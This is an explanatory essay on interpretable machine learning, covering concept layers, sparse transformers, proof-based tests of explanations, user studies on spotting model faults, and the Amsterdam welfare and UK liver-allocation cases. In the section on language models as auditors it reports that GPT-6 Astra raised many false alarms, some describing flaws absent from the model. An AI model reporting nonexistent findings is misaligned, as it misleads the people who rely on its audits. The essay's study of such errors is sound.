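Even if a concept layer doesn't show everything a network computes, it might make the network less sensitive to irrelevant details. Tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image or a recording can completely alter a neural network's output. A network that has to represent its input as human concepts may have less opportunity to rely on irrelevant details.

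*Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) tests models that predict the emotions in film music. Experts had rated 360 excerpts for eight qualities, including fear, tenderness and tension. The interpretable model predicts seven musical features, such as dissonance and rhythmic complexity, then calculates each emotion rating as a weighted sum of those features.

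The researchers compared the interpretable model with two black boxes. One predicted the emotions directly. The other had the same layer of seven values as the interpretable model, but they hadn't trained those values to represent anything, so the network's layout couldn't explain a difference between those two models. They also included a version of each black box trained on inputs altered to cause errors, which is called adversarial training. They trained each of the five models ten times from different random starting points, then measured how much small, deliberately harmful changes to the music increased each model's error.

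When the music was altered, the errors of the two black boxes rose most and varied most between runs. The interpretable model's error rose much less, about as much as those of the adversarially trained models, although it had not been trained on altered music. On unaltered music, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.73 and 0.70 for the black boxes and 0.67 and 0.66 for their adversarially trained versions. It therefore lost about as much accuracy as the adversarially trained models, but took less computation to train.

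Hoedt and colleagues point out that they studied only one interpretable model and one task. Another limitation is that the interpretable model learned its musical features from a collection of 5,000 excerpts, while the black boxes learned only from the film music. The interpretable model's advantage may come from training on more music rather than from the meaning of the seven values. Training a black box on the same 5,000 excerpts for some other purpose would help separate the two explanations.

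The test set was also small, at 36 excerpts (a tenth of 360). The statistical test appears to treat the ten runs on each excerpt as 360 independent results, which would make the difference look more certain than it is. The researchers measured robustness with only one method of finding harmful changes. Another method might find more damaging ones, and only formal verification can rule that out. Still, the gap between the interpretable model and the black boxes was large, and the experiment would be worth repeating with images or medical data.

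### Language models

Language models pose the same problem on a much larger scale. Steerling-8B shows that developers can build a concept layer into a general-purpose language model, and the loss in performance appears moderate.

But part of each prediction bypasses the named concepts, so Steerling-8B resembles the bird model with 500 unnamed values. It is useful to learn that a concept had a large influence on a word, but a reader who finds no sign of a troubling concept can't conclude that the model ignored it, because the information may have bypassed the named concepts or been included in a score with a harmless name. Nobody could check all of Steerling-8B's 33,000 concepts by hand either. Caruana and colleagues thought the 4,000 terms in their readmission model were already too many.

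Some developers put the readable part outside the language model. Skirzyński and colleagues describe typed decision models, in which a language model answers a fixed set of questions and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an AI agent may take its next action. This is a concept bottleneck model whose concepts are questions. If the developer writes the rule by hand instead of fitting it to the model's answers, the rule can't learn to exploit information hidden in them. An auditor can check the whole rule, but not how the language model arrives at its answers.

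A different approach simplifies the connections within the network. In an ordinary transformer, almost every unit in one layer affects almost every unit in the next. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes models in which training forces most of these connections to zero. The researchers then looked for circuits, the smallest parts of the network that can still do a particular simple task. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predict text about equally well.

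Another test checked whether the circuits were responsible for the model's performance. Switching off only the few units in a circuit made the model much worse at the task. This is stronger evidence than a plausible picture next to a similarity score, because it shows that the circuit is both sufficient and necessary for the task.

However, a circuit explains only one task on one kind of input, and the same connection may play a different part in another circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tried to explain single connections. It compared two sparse models, one trained on computer code and the other on simple stories, with ordinary models, including one with 70 million parameters. A substantial share of the sparse models' remaining connections passed the paper's two checks for having an understandable role, far more than in the ordinary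 models. The other connections remain unexplained, and any of them could matter for a behaviour that worries an auditor.

The OpenAI researchers also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they had difficulty keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero connections. One possible workaround is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. Researchers could then study the sparse model to learn about the ordinary one, if the translation preserves the behaviour they care about.

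### Testing an explanation with a proof

Researchers also need a way to tell whether an explanation of a network is good enough. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed using the explanation to prove how accurate the network is. They studied small transformers that pick the largest number from a short list.

A program can prove how accurately a network finds the largest number in a list by testing it on every possible list. This requires no understanding of the network, but there are about 17 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and each number added to the list multiplies the work by 64. Understanding how the network works can reduce that work. If the network attends more to larger numbers and then copies the number it attends to, the program doesn't have to try every list. It only has to prove that the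 difference in attention is always large enough and that the copying works.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies for proving a minimum accuracy on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations led to tighter guarantees. A wrong explanation makes the guaranteed accuracy lower than the real accuracy, but it can't produce a false guarantee because a program checks every step. Proofs are therefore a stricter test than asking whether an explanation sounds convincing, since a misleading explanation can easily sound convincing.

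The main obstacle was the part of each network that had no recognisable structure. A short proof has to assume that this part causes as much error as possible. In a network with many layers, these worst-case assumptions compound until the proof's guarantee is worthless, even if the unstructured parts hardly ever cause a mistake in practice.

None of this work comes close to explaining the strongest current systems. Companies rarely disclose the size of their best models, but the largest open models have a trillion parameters or more, tens of thousands of times the number of connections in the sparse models. The compact proofs cover networks that can only find the largest number in a list, a task whose correct answer is easy to define exactly. Steerling-8B is much closer to practical use, but its developers compared it with open models of about the same size, and its concept layer explains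 only Steerling-8B itself.

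## Do people find the faults in a model they can read?

An additive model's curves describe it completely, so its readers don't have to worry about a bone-spur score that also depends on something else. But they still have to notice when a curve is wrong. Several research groups have tested whether people notice such faults, often by giving them a model with a fault the researchers already knew about. The results are discouraging, although few of the participants resembled professional auditors.

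### One bedroom, three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online. They preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model.

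Within each experiment, everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and almost always the same prediction. Only the presentation of the model varied. Some participants had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one with eight. About half of each group saw the coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The rest saw only the prediction.

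In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, but they followed the model no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model without its coefficients. On ordinary apartments, people with a model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying the model.

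The last two apartments tested whether participants would catch the model's mistakes. The linear model adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overprices an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw the model's coefficients, including this one, corrected the overestimate less than those who didn't. The other apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The groups didn't differ clearly in how far they departed from the model's prediction, but people who saw the coefficients ended up further from the actual sale price.

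| Experiment | People | What changed | Did people who saw the coefficients correct the three-bathroom price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes, F(1,994) = 8.81, p = 0.003 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Yes, p < 0.001 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No clear difference, p = 0.85 |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction | Yes, p < 0.001 |
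| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No clear difference, p = 0.996 |

The second experiment ruled out confusion about New York prices as the explanation. The third measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the model's prediction. Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway. People moved about equally far whether they saw two features with coefficients or eight without them. Calling the black box a "human expert" made no clear difference either.

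But in the third experiment, people who saw the coefficients were no longer at a disadvantage, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they estimated the price. Those who knew the two coefficients could work out the model's inflated prediction. Those who didn't seem to have assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower, and staying close to that lower number happened to help them. In the third experiment, the number on the screen was instead their own first estimate of the price.

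The other suggested reason is that the coefficients distract people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment tested this by dropping the guessing step and showing half the participants a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, seeing the coefficients still did harm, so anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation. With the message, the difference essentially disappeared. (On an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, a small difference may have remained.)

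Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call the problem information overload. That explanation fits the result, but two coefficients are not much information. Perhaps seeing how the model calculated the price made the price look justified. The message would have helped in either case, because it told people what to look at and asked them to take it into account.

Coefficients can still help people find faults, and the researchers found this one by reading them. They saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and made up an apartment to exploit this. They note that a black box would have been harder to analyse in this way. The researchers were looking for where the model might fail, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another for a flat fee.

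### A spike at age 38

Data scientists are closer to real auditors. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 of them models that predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, after planting several common problems in the data. Six participants had an explainable boosting machine, and the other five had boosted trees with post-hoc explanations from SHAP. The researchers asked about each problem area in turn, such as the relationship between age and income, and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

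| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The average age, 38, replaced the real age of 10 per cent of high earners | 4 |
| The same kind of federal job appeared under three names | 1 |
| Two features both recorded education | 3 |
| Working hours were sorted into arbitrary groups | 3 |
| The data came from 1994, but the question was about today | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

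On average, participants noticed about two and a half of the six problems. That average overstates what they found by reading the model, because people can recognise the last two problems from general knowledge of data. The first four affect what the plots show, and participants noticed those 11 times out of a possible 44.

The false ages produced a spike at 38 in the model's predictions, much like the sudden drop at 332 in the intensive-care model. One participant using the boosting machine saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants were also confident, rating their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

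Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Those with the additive model answered questions about its plots more accurately than those with SHAP, and found the work less demanding. This is evidence for readable models, although the two groups had different underlying models as well as different plots. But understanding was shallow in both groups. Only 1.9 per cent could say accurately what the vertical axis of a feature's plot meant.

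The researchers showed some participants explanations with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants found the model less reasonable, especially if they were using the additive model, but they did not rate it as less ready for use. About two thirds of all survey participants thought the model was ready.

People with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, though Kaur and colleagues had not preregistered this analysis. Experienced participants could still miss faults. One with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in the nonsensical version, while another with only two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties.

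### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

A reader may also need to recognise when a particular prediction is wrong. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can do this for image classifiers, in 19 studies with 50 people each. Two of the four methods they tested, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, use prototypes. ProtoPNet is the bird classifier that Chen and colleagues built, and ProtoTree arranges its prototypes as questions in a decision tree.

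In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. They believed 73 per cent of ProtoPNet's correct predictions, but also 54 per cent of its wrong ones. For ProtoTree the figures were 66 and 63 per cent, so its explanations barely helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. Participants believed 67 per cent of wrong predictions when the explanation was a heatmap from GradCAM, a post-hoc method.

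In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. When the model was right, participants succeeded 55 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet, 34 per cent with ProtoTree and 71 per cent with GradCAM. When the model was wrong, which is when a user most needs help, the success rate with GradCAM fell to 26 per cent.

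People answered 87 per cent of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so a failure to understand decision trees doesn't explain ProtoTree's poor result. One likely reason is that their judgements of similarity had almost nothing in common with the model's. The full tree has 511 questions, which overwhelmed people in a pilot, so Kim and colleagues shortened the task to the last two questions on each path.

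*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that this design hid the similarity scores and didn't follow the models' procedure. It also argues that people can't reliably rate vague qualities on a fine scale. The study is also limited by its subject, which Kim and colleagues chose because most people know little about it and would have to rely on the explanations. An ornithologist might have rejected many of the wrong answers immediately.

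### Do experts do better?

Defenders of interpretable models can reasonably object that none of these people were auditors. An auditor may have weeks instead of minutes, knows the field, and can change the model to see what happens. The best evidence for this objection is still that doctors recognised the asthma effect in the pneumonia data. But the project team overlooked similar patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain, and one success doesn't show how often experts succeed.

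In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested people who knew the field, though not as auditors. In one study, 168 people who worked in education used models that predict which students will fail. In another, 168 people from the property business used models that predict which houses will sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one black box and one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression.

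Participants did about equally well with black boxes and interpretable models, both at predicting a model's output and at naming its most important feature. They found the interpretable models more confusing. When they had a diagram of a decision tree, they often named the feature in its first question, whether or not it was the most important.

These results provide little evidence on whether people can find faults, because neither task included one. All participants also received a list of how important each feature was to the model, so they could answer the second question even when the model was a black box. Bell and colleagues add that some people misunderstood that question and named the feature that mattered most for one student or house. The study does show that people who know the field can still misread a small decision tree.

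Experts do have suitable tools. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents GAM Changer, which lets people inspect and edit the curves of an additive model. Its developers asked seven data scientists who build such models at work to look for surprising patterns and edit five features. The study evaluated whether the tool was usable and would fit their work, but did not measure how many known faults they could find. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 people, from novices to experts, answered questions about the plots of a newer kind of additive model. The questions tested whether they could read the plots, but not whether they would notice something wrong in them.

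None of these studies gave doctors or loan officers a model with planted faults, plenty of time and an editing tool, and then counted the faults they found. The objection may well be right, but it needs an experiment of that kind to support it.

Such an experiment should probably also let people work together. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) reports, from interviews in industry, that interpretability work is cooperative and that data scientists use plots to discuss a model with colleagues in other departments. In the pneumonia project, the modellers found the strange rule and the doctors explained it. Working alone, a data scientist might see a spike without knowing whether it is plausible, and a doctor might never open the plot.

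### What made faults easier to notice

In the apartment experiments, forming their own opinion before seeing the model helped people. A hospital could apply this to an additive model by asking doctors to sketch how they expect risk to change with age before showing them the model's curve. This goes beyond the evidence, since the experiments were about prices and not curves, but it would be easy to test.

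Warnings about unusual cases also helped. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose training a second model to detect such cases and alert the user. This would work equally well with a black box, because the alert depends only on the case. The researchers also suggest hiding the coefficients until somebody asks for them.

Even when Kaur and colleagues asked specifically about age and income, seven of the 11 data scientists didn't question the spike. The warning in the apartment experiment was more specific than that question, because it identified the peculiarity. An auditor can write such a warning only after somebody has found the problem or at least suspects it.

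Shorter models seem easier to check. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices. Splitting a long model into short rules may not help. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examined three methods that add up the effects of many easy-to-read rules. Several rules about the same feature often applied to one case and pushed the prediction in opposite directions, so no single rule showed how that feature affected the result. The paper's concern is the mental work of tracing one prediction through all the rules.

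### Language models as inspectors

A program can inspect curves without fatigue, and large language models contain some information about most subjects. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 inspect additive models by turning each curve into a list of values and giving it one curve at a time. The whole pneumonia model was too long for GPT-4 to process at once, but its longest curve took up about a fourteenth of the available space.

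GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. Bordt and colleagues also asked it for surprising patterns in the curve for creatinine, a blood measurement that usually rises when the kidneys fail. GPT-4 replied that the predicted risk of death fell at very high levels, possibly because too few patients had such levels or because those patients received more aggressive care. A clinician rated this answer accurate and potentially useful.

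A language model might repeat what it learned about a subject in training instead of reading the curve. To test this, Bordt and colleagues swapped the values for men and women in a model that predicts who survived the *Titanic*. GPT-4 correctly described the altered model as favouring men and called this counterintuitive. The researchers still treat its answers as suggestions for experts to verify, and one good comment about creatinine doesn't show how many other faults GPT-4 would miss.

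Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, measured that with a much stronger system, GPT-6 Astra. They trained eight models, including explainable boosting machines and neural networks, on records of stroke patients. They made 24 altered copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an implausible step at a certain age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. The underestimates were large enough to lower a 50 per cent risk to 27 per cent.

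Astra audited each model three times. It could send in invented patients and see the predictions, but it couldn't look inside the model. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of the 24 altered models, and all three misses were on the same model. This suggests an inspector doesn't need a readable model to find large faults of these kinds.

However, Astra had instructions to report problems in three forms, which matched the three kinds of planted flaw. A simple script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for those kinds found all 24. A language model would be more valuable if it could find kinds of faults that nobody had listed, but this experiment didn't measure that.

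Astra also raised many false alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 per cent failed the check. Most of these described real steps in the model that were too small to count, but 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model at all. Someone using Astra as an auditor would have to check its reports, which a program can do by querying the model again.

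The surprising patterns that Astra found in the unaltered models need a different check, because a model can contain a pattern that isn't true of patients. Of the 601 unexpected relationships Astra listed, only 11 per cent held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent for randomly chosen pairs of features. An ordinary statistical search did better, at 28 per cent, though it listed only its strongest candidates. When Liu and Yang kept only the relationships that also held in the training data, the figures were 33 per cent for Astra and 30 per cent for the search.

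## What happened when interpretable models were used on real cases?

In most experiments on finding faults, researchers planted the faults themselves, so they knew what a careful reader should notice. Officials who put a model into use don't know in advance which faults to look for. Amsterdam tested a readable model on welfare applicants, and the UK's transplant service has used readable models since 2018 to decide which patient gets the first offer of a donated liver. The models in both places had serious faults, and people found most of them by running the models on real or invented cases.

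### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each welfare application and passes those that seem suspicious to the city's investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to replace the caseworker's initial review. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of investigations, without bias against vulnerable groups.

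Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine with 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postal codes. The model flagged every application with a score above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for the project in a public register of algorithms, one employee then checked whether the case deserved an investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

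The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The label it learned to predict, "investigation-worthy", recorded city employees' conclusions, which the city admitted were partly a matter of interpretation. If employees had wrongly given the label to more foreigners than Dutch people, the model could have learned to do the same. The curve for assets would show what the model had learned about assets, but not how much of that came from the applicants and how much from the employees' judgments.

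### Which wrong flags count

The city measured fairness by the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in their group. It reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden, and that this burden should fall evenly on different groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by an investigative newsroom, gives figures for the first version of the model:

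| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should not be flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but their false positive rate was 70 per cent higher. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants counted as worth investigating, compared with 47 per cent of Dutch applicants. The city's measure showed a smaller gap because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group could be wrongly flagged.

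Even if the model had been perfectly equal on the city's measure, wrongly flagging 15 per cent of all applicants in each group, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 37 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 28 per cent for a Dutch one. On the measure in the last row of the table, Dutch applicants fared worse, because flags on them were more often wrong. The city had to choose between the measures, which conflict because the share of applicants with something to investigate differed between the groups. It rejected the one in the last row, which it considered too focused on the model's efficiency.

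### From the first test to the pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Employees re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the test showed that people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also found that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often.

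Some of the model's 15 features had evidently acted as proxies for nationality. The developers tried to remove this effect by reweighting the training data, which means counting some cases more heavily than others. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones are labelled "investigation-worthy". If each labelled non-Western applicant counts as 5/6 of a case and each unlabelled one as 5/4, the non-Western group has weighted totals of 50 labelled and 50 unlabelled cases. Swapping the two weights for the Western group gives it the same totals. Nationality then no longer predicts the label, so features that act only as proxies for nationality don't help the model predict the label.

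The method worked on the measure the city had chosen, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrong flags. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch people in the share of flags that were wrong had grown substantially. The model had also become less fair to full-time parents, who had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. The city hadn't checked parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model might still discriminate against, for example, women with a migration background, even if it treated migrants as a whole fairly.

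Comments from an advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates led the city to drop some features, including age, from the model. In March 2022 the council nevertheless called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, an objection that no change to the model could have answered.

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 live applications and ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the city's register. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly better at picking out cases that deserved an investigation. The bias had also reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men.

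The model flagged too many applicants because more than half of its training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only around 7 per cent of the welfare population. If the true share among applicants was also 7 per cent, the training share was exactly 50 per cent, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real chance of about 9 per cent that a case was worth investigating. The city would then have needed a cut-off of about 0.94 to flag only people with a real chance above 56 per cent. Lighthouse Reports considers this problem easy to fix by raising the cut-off.

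The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Some of the change may be chance. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 13.5 per cent of the men and 16.5 per cent of the women, the women's rate would be 22 per cent higher. The standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 percentage points, so a gap at least this large would appear roughly one time in ten even if the model treated men and women alike. The employees who decided which flags were wrong may also have judged the groups differently. The reversed bias ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' own, but nobody has shown that this explains the reversal.

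The project team wanted about another year of testing, but in late November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, announced he was stopping the pilot. The city estimated it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions it had found, in its own analysis, to be biased against women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, objected that going back was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, and said nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

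### How much the audit could see

The journalists had several versions of the model and could test how it scored invented applicants, but they could not measure real error rates this way. Data protection law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to the city, which ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, as far as its journalists know.

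The totals covered eight ways of dividing applicants, such as by gender, citizenship or parenthood, but only one at a time, so they can't show whether de Zwart was right about women with a migration background. The journalists also had to trust the city's numbers. They saw no sign of manipulation, and the results largely agreed with the city's internal reports. But the city couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from the published ones by more than rounding would explain.

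The formula's readability played only a small part. It let outsiders confirm that the formula contained no protected attribute, but leaving those attributes out gave little protection against bias. The evidence of bias came from counting wrong flags in each group, which the city could have done just as well with a black-box model.

### Five years to live

The UK's liver score has a different kind of fault, which someone did find by reading the score. The National Liver Offering Scheme began on 20 March 2018. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. Now a program ranks patients across the country for most livers from brain-dead donors.

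For each liver, the program predicts how long every patient would live with it and how long they would live without a transplant. The difference is the Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The calculation uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient, so a patient's score is different for each liver, as the British Liver Trust explains. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the models behind the score are interpretable regressions, but the whole calculation is too complicated for doctors or patients to work through in their heads. In Lipton's terms, the score is closer to decomposable than to simulatable.

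The predictions stop after five years. If $S(t)$ is the chance that a patient is still alive after $t$ years, the score is

$$\text{TBS} = \int_0^5 S_{\text{transplant}}(t)\,dt - \int_0^5 S_{\text{waiting}}(t)\,dt$$

Each integral is the number of years that the patient can expect to live within the next five. An example with invented numbers shows what this does to younger patients:

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
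|---|---|---|
| Expected life without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year |
| Part of it within five years | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| Expected life with a transplant | 35 years | 15 years |
| Part of it within five years | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Gain over a lifetime | 32 years | 14 years |
| Gain that the score counts | 2 years | 3.5 years |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years from it. The coefficient for age could be correct in both models. The problem is that the models predict survival over only five years, a period the developers chose because data were readily available for it but not for longer follow-up.

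A patient group described this fault in 2015, three years before the scheme started. It warned that capping survival at five years would underestimate how much younger patients stood to gain. So reading the specification was enough to find the problem, but the scheme started with the cap and still had it after a revision in 2022.

The cap also means that survival after a transplant hardly affects the ranking. About 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so nearly everyone's predicted survival under the cap is about 4.5 years. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures how soon patients would die without a transplant, even though the designers' main argument for the scheme was that it took survival after a transplant into account.

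The issue reached the public in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with cystic fibrosis. She had discovered by accident that the score existed. The health service repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand it, and she had no way to appeal. She then found an online calculator that the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team had built, and she used it to see how the score treated patients her age without needing to understand the models. Outsiders can build a working calculator only if they have the formula, and nobody outside the company that makes COMPAS has the formula for it.

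### How cancer came to lengthen life

A second fault was much harder to find by reading the score. The part that estimates survival on the waiting list predicted that patients with cancer would live longer than otherwise identical patients without it. The asthma rule in the pneumonia data was similar, but there a doctor could point to an asthma term with the wrong sign. The liver score has no such term for cancer because it uses one set of models for patients with cancer and another for patients without, each fitted to different people.

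Regression models for survival commonly have the form

$$S(t) = S_0(t)^{\exp(\beta \cdot x)}$$

where $S_0(t)$ is a baseline survival curve, $x$ the patient's features and $\beta$ their coefficients. Imagine that the only feature is a severity score from 0 to 8. The model for patients without cancer has a coefficient of 0.3 and a baseline survival of 95 per cent after one year. The cancer model has a coefficient of 0.1 and a baseline of 93 per cent. Both coefficients are positive, so in both models sicker patients die sooner, and the baseline is slightly worse with cancer. A doctor reading either model would probably see nothing wrong. The trouble appears when a program runs the same patient through both:

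| Severity | Predicted one-year survival without cancer | Predicted one-year survival with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 84% | 90% |
| 8 | 57% | 85% |

In an example with invented numbers, a cancer diagnosis raises the sickest patient's predicted chance of surviving the year from 57 to 85 per cent, which makes a transplant look less urgent. Narayanan and colleagues say the real fault was also invisible in the coefficients and could be detected only by simulating patients. They suspect that the cancer patients in the data were younger or healthier in other ways.

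For most of the first three years of the UK's liver allocation scheme, its score rarely allocated a liver to anyone with cancer. The scheme's monitoring committee noticed early on, by counting offers, that these patients were getting few. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a paper on updating the score, records an agreement in November 2019 to review their access. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) later argued for transparency.

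### What the scheme's defenders say

Raj and colleagues defended the score in the same journal. According to a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, they argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers, and that an early transplant may be bad for them because the cancer can return. This is a medical reason to let some of these patients wait, and it may explain the pattern in the data, but it doesn't explain why adding cancer to a patient's record, with everything else unchanged, should lengthen their predicted survival.

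The defenders' better argument is that fewer people have died waiting for a liver. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues report that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years (p < 0.0001), while survival after a transplant did not get worse. Before the launch, the developers simulated how different models would have allocated livers to patients whose records they hadn't used for fitting, and the combined score performed best. Similar simulations might also have exposed the faults if anyone had broken the results down by age or compared the same patient with and without cancer. Narayanan and colleagues say the early simulations contained clear signs that survival after a transplant had little effect on the score.

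The later figures are less impressive. Before the scheme, 10 or 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* from October 2025. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent depending on the year patients joined, so at least one year was worse than any before the scheme. Survival one year after a transplant did not differ significantly. The pandemic disrupted some of these years. The scheme also moved from regional to national offers when it introduced the score, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this move, or a better measure of need, accounts for much of the improvement. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes.

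Even if the score saved lives overall, younger patients could be worse off. The total number of deaths doesn't show who died or how many years of life they lost.

### Repairs

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's coefficients and baseline survival curves on 4 October 2022, partly to correct the disadvantage for patients with cancer. This was nearly three years after the agreement to review the score. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement from April 2025, seven patient organisations were still asking whether the change had worked.

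The models for patients without cancer included a term for whether the patient was in hospital. In May 2023, after a discussion among its advisers, the service set that term to zero. Readable models are supposed to allow this kind of repair, but the other coefficients were fitted with the term included, so they may no longer be right without it.

Some faults were outside the formulas. On 11 September 2019, while updating its kidney and pancreas schemes, the service accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. The change altered how many patients appeared by name when the program searched for a match, and the service removed it eight days later. An auditor could not have detected it from a complete list of coefficients.

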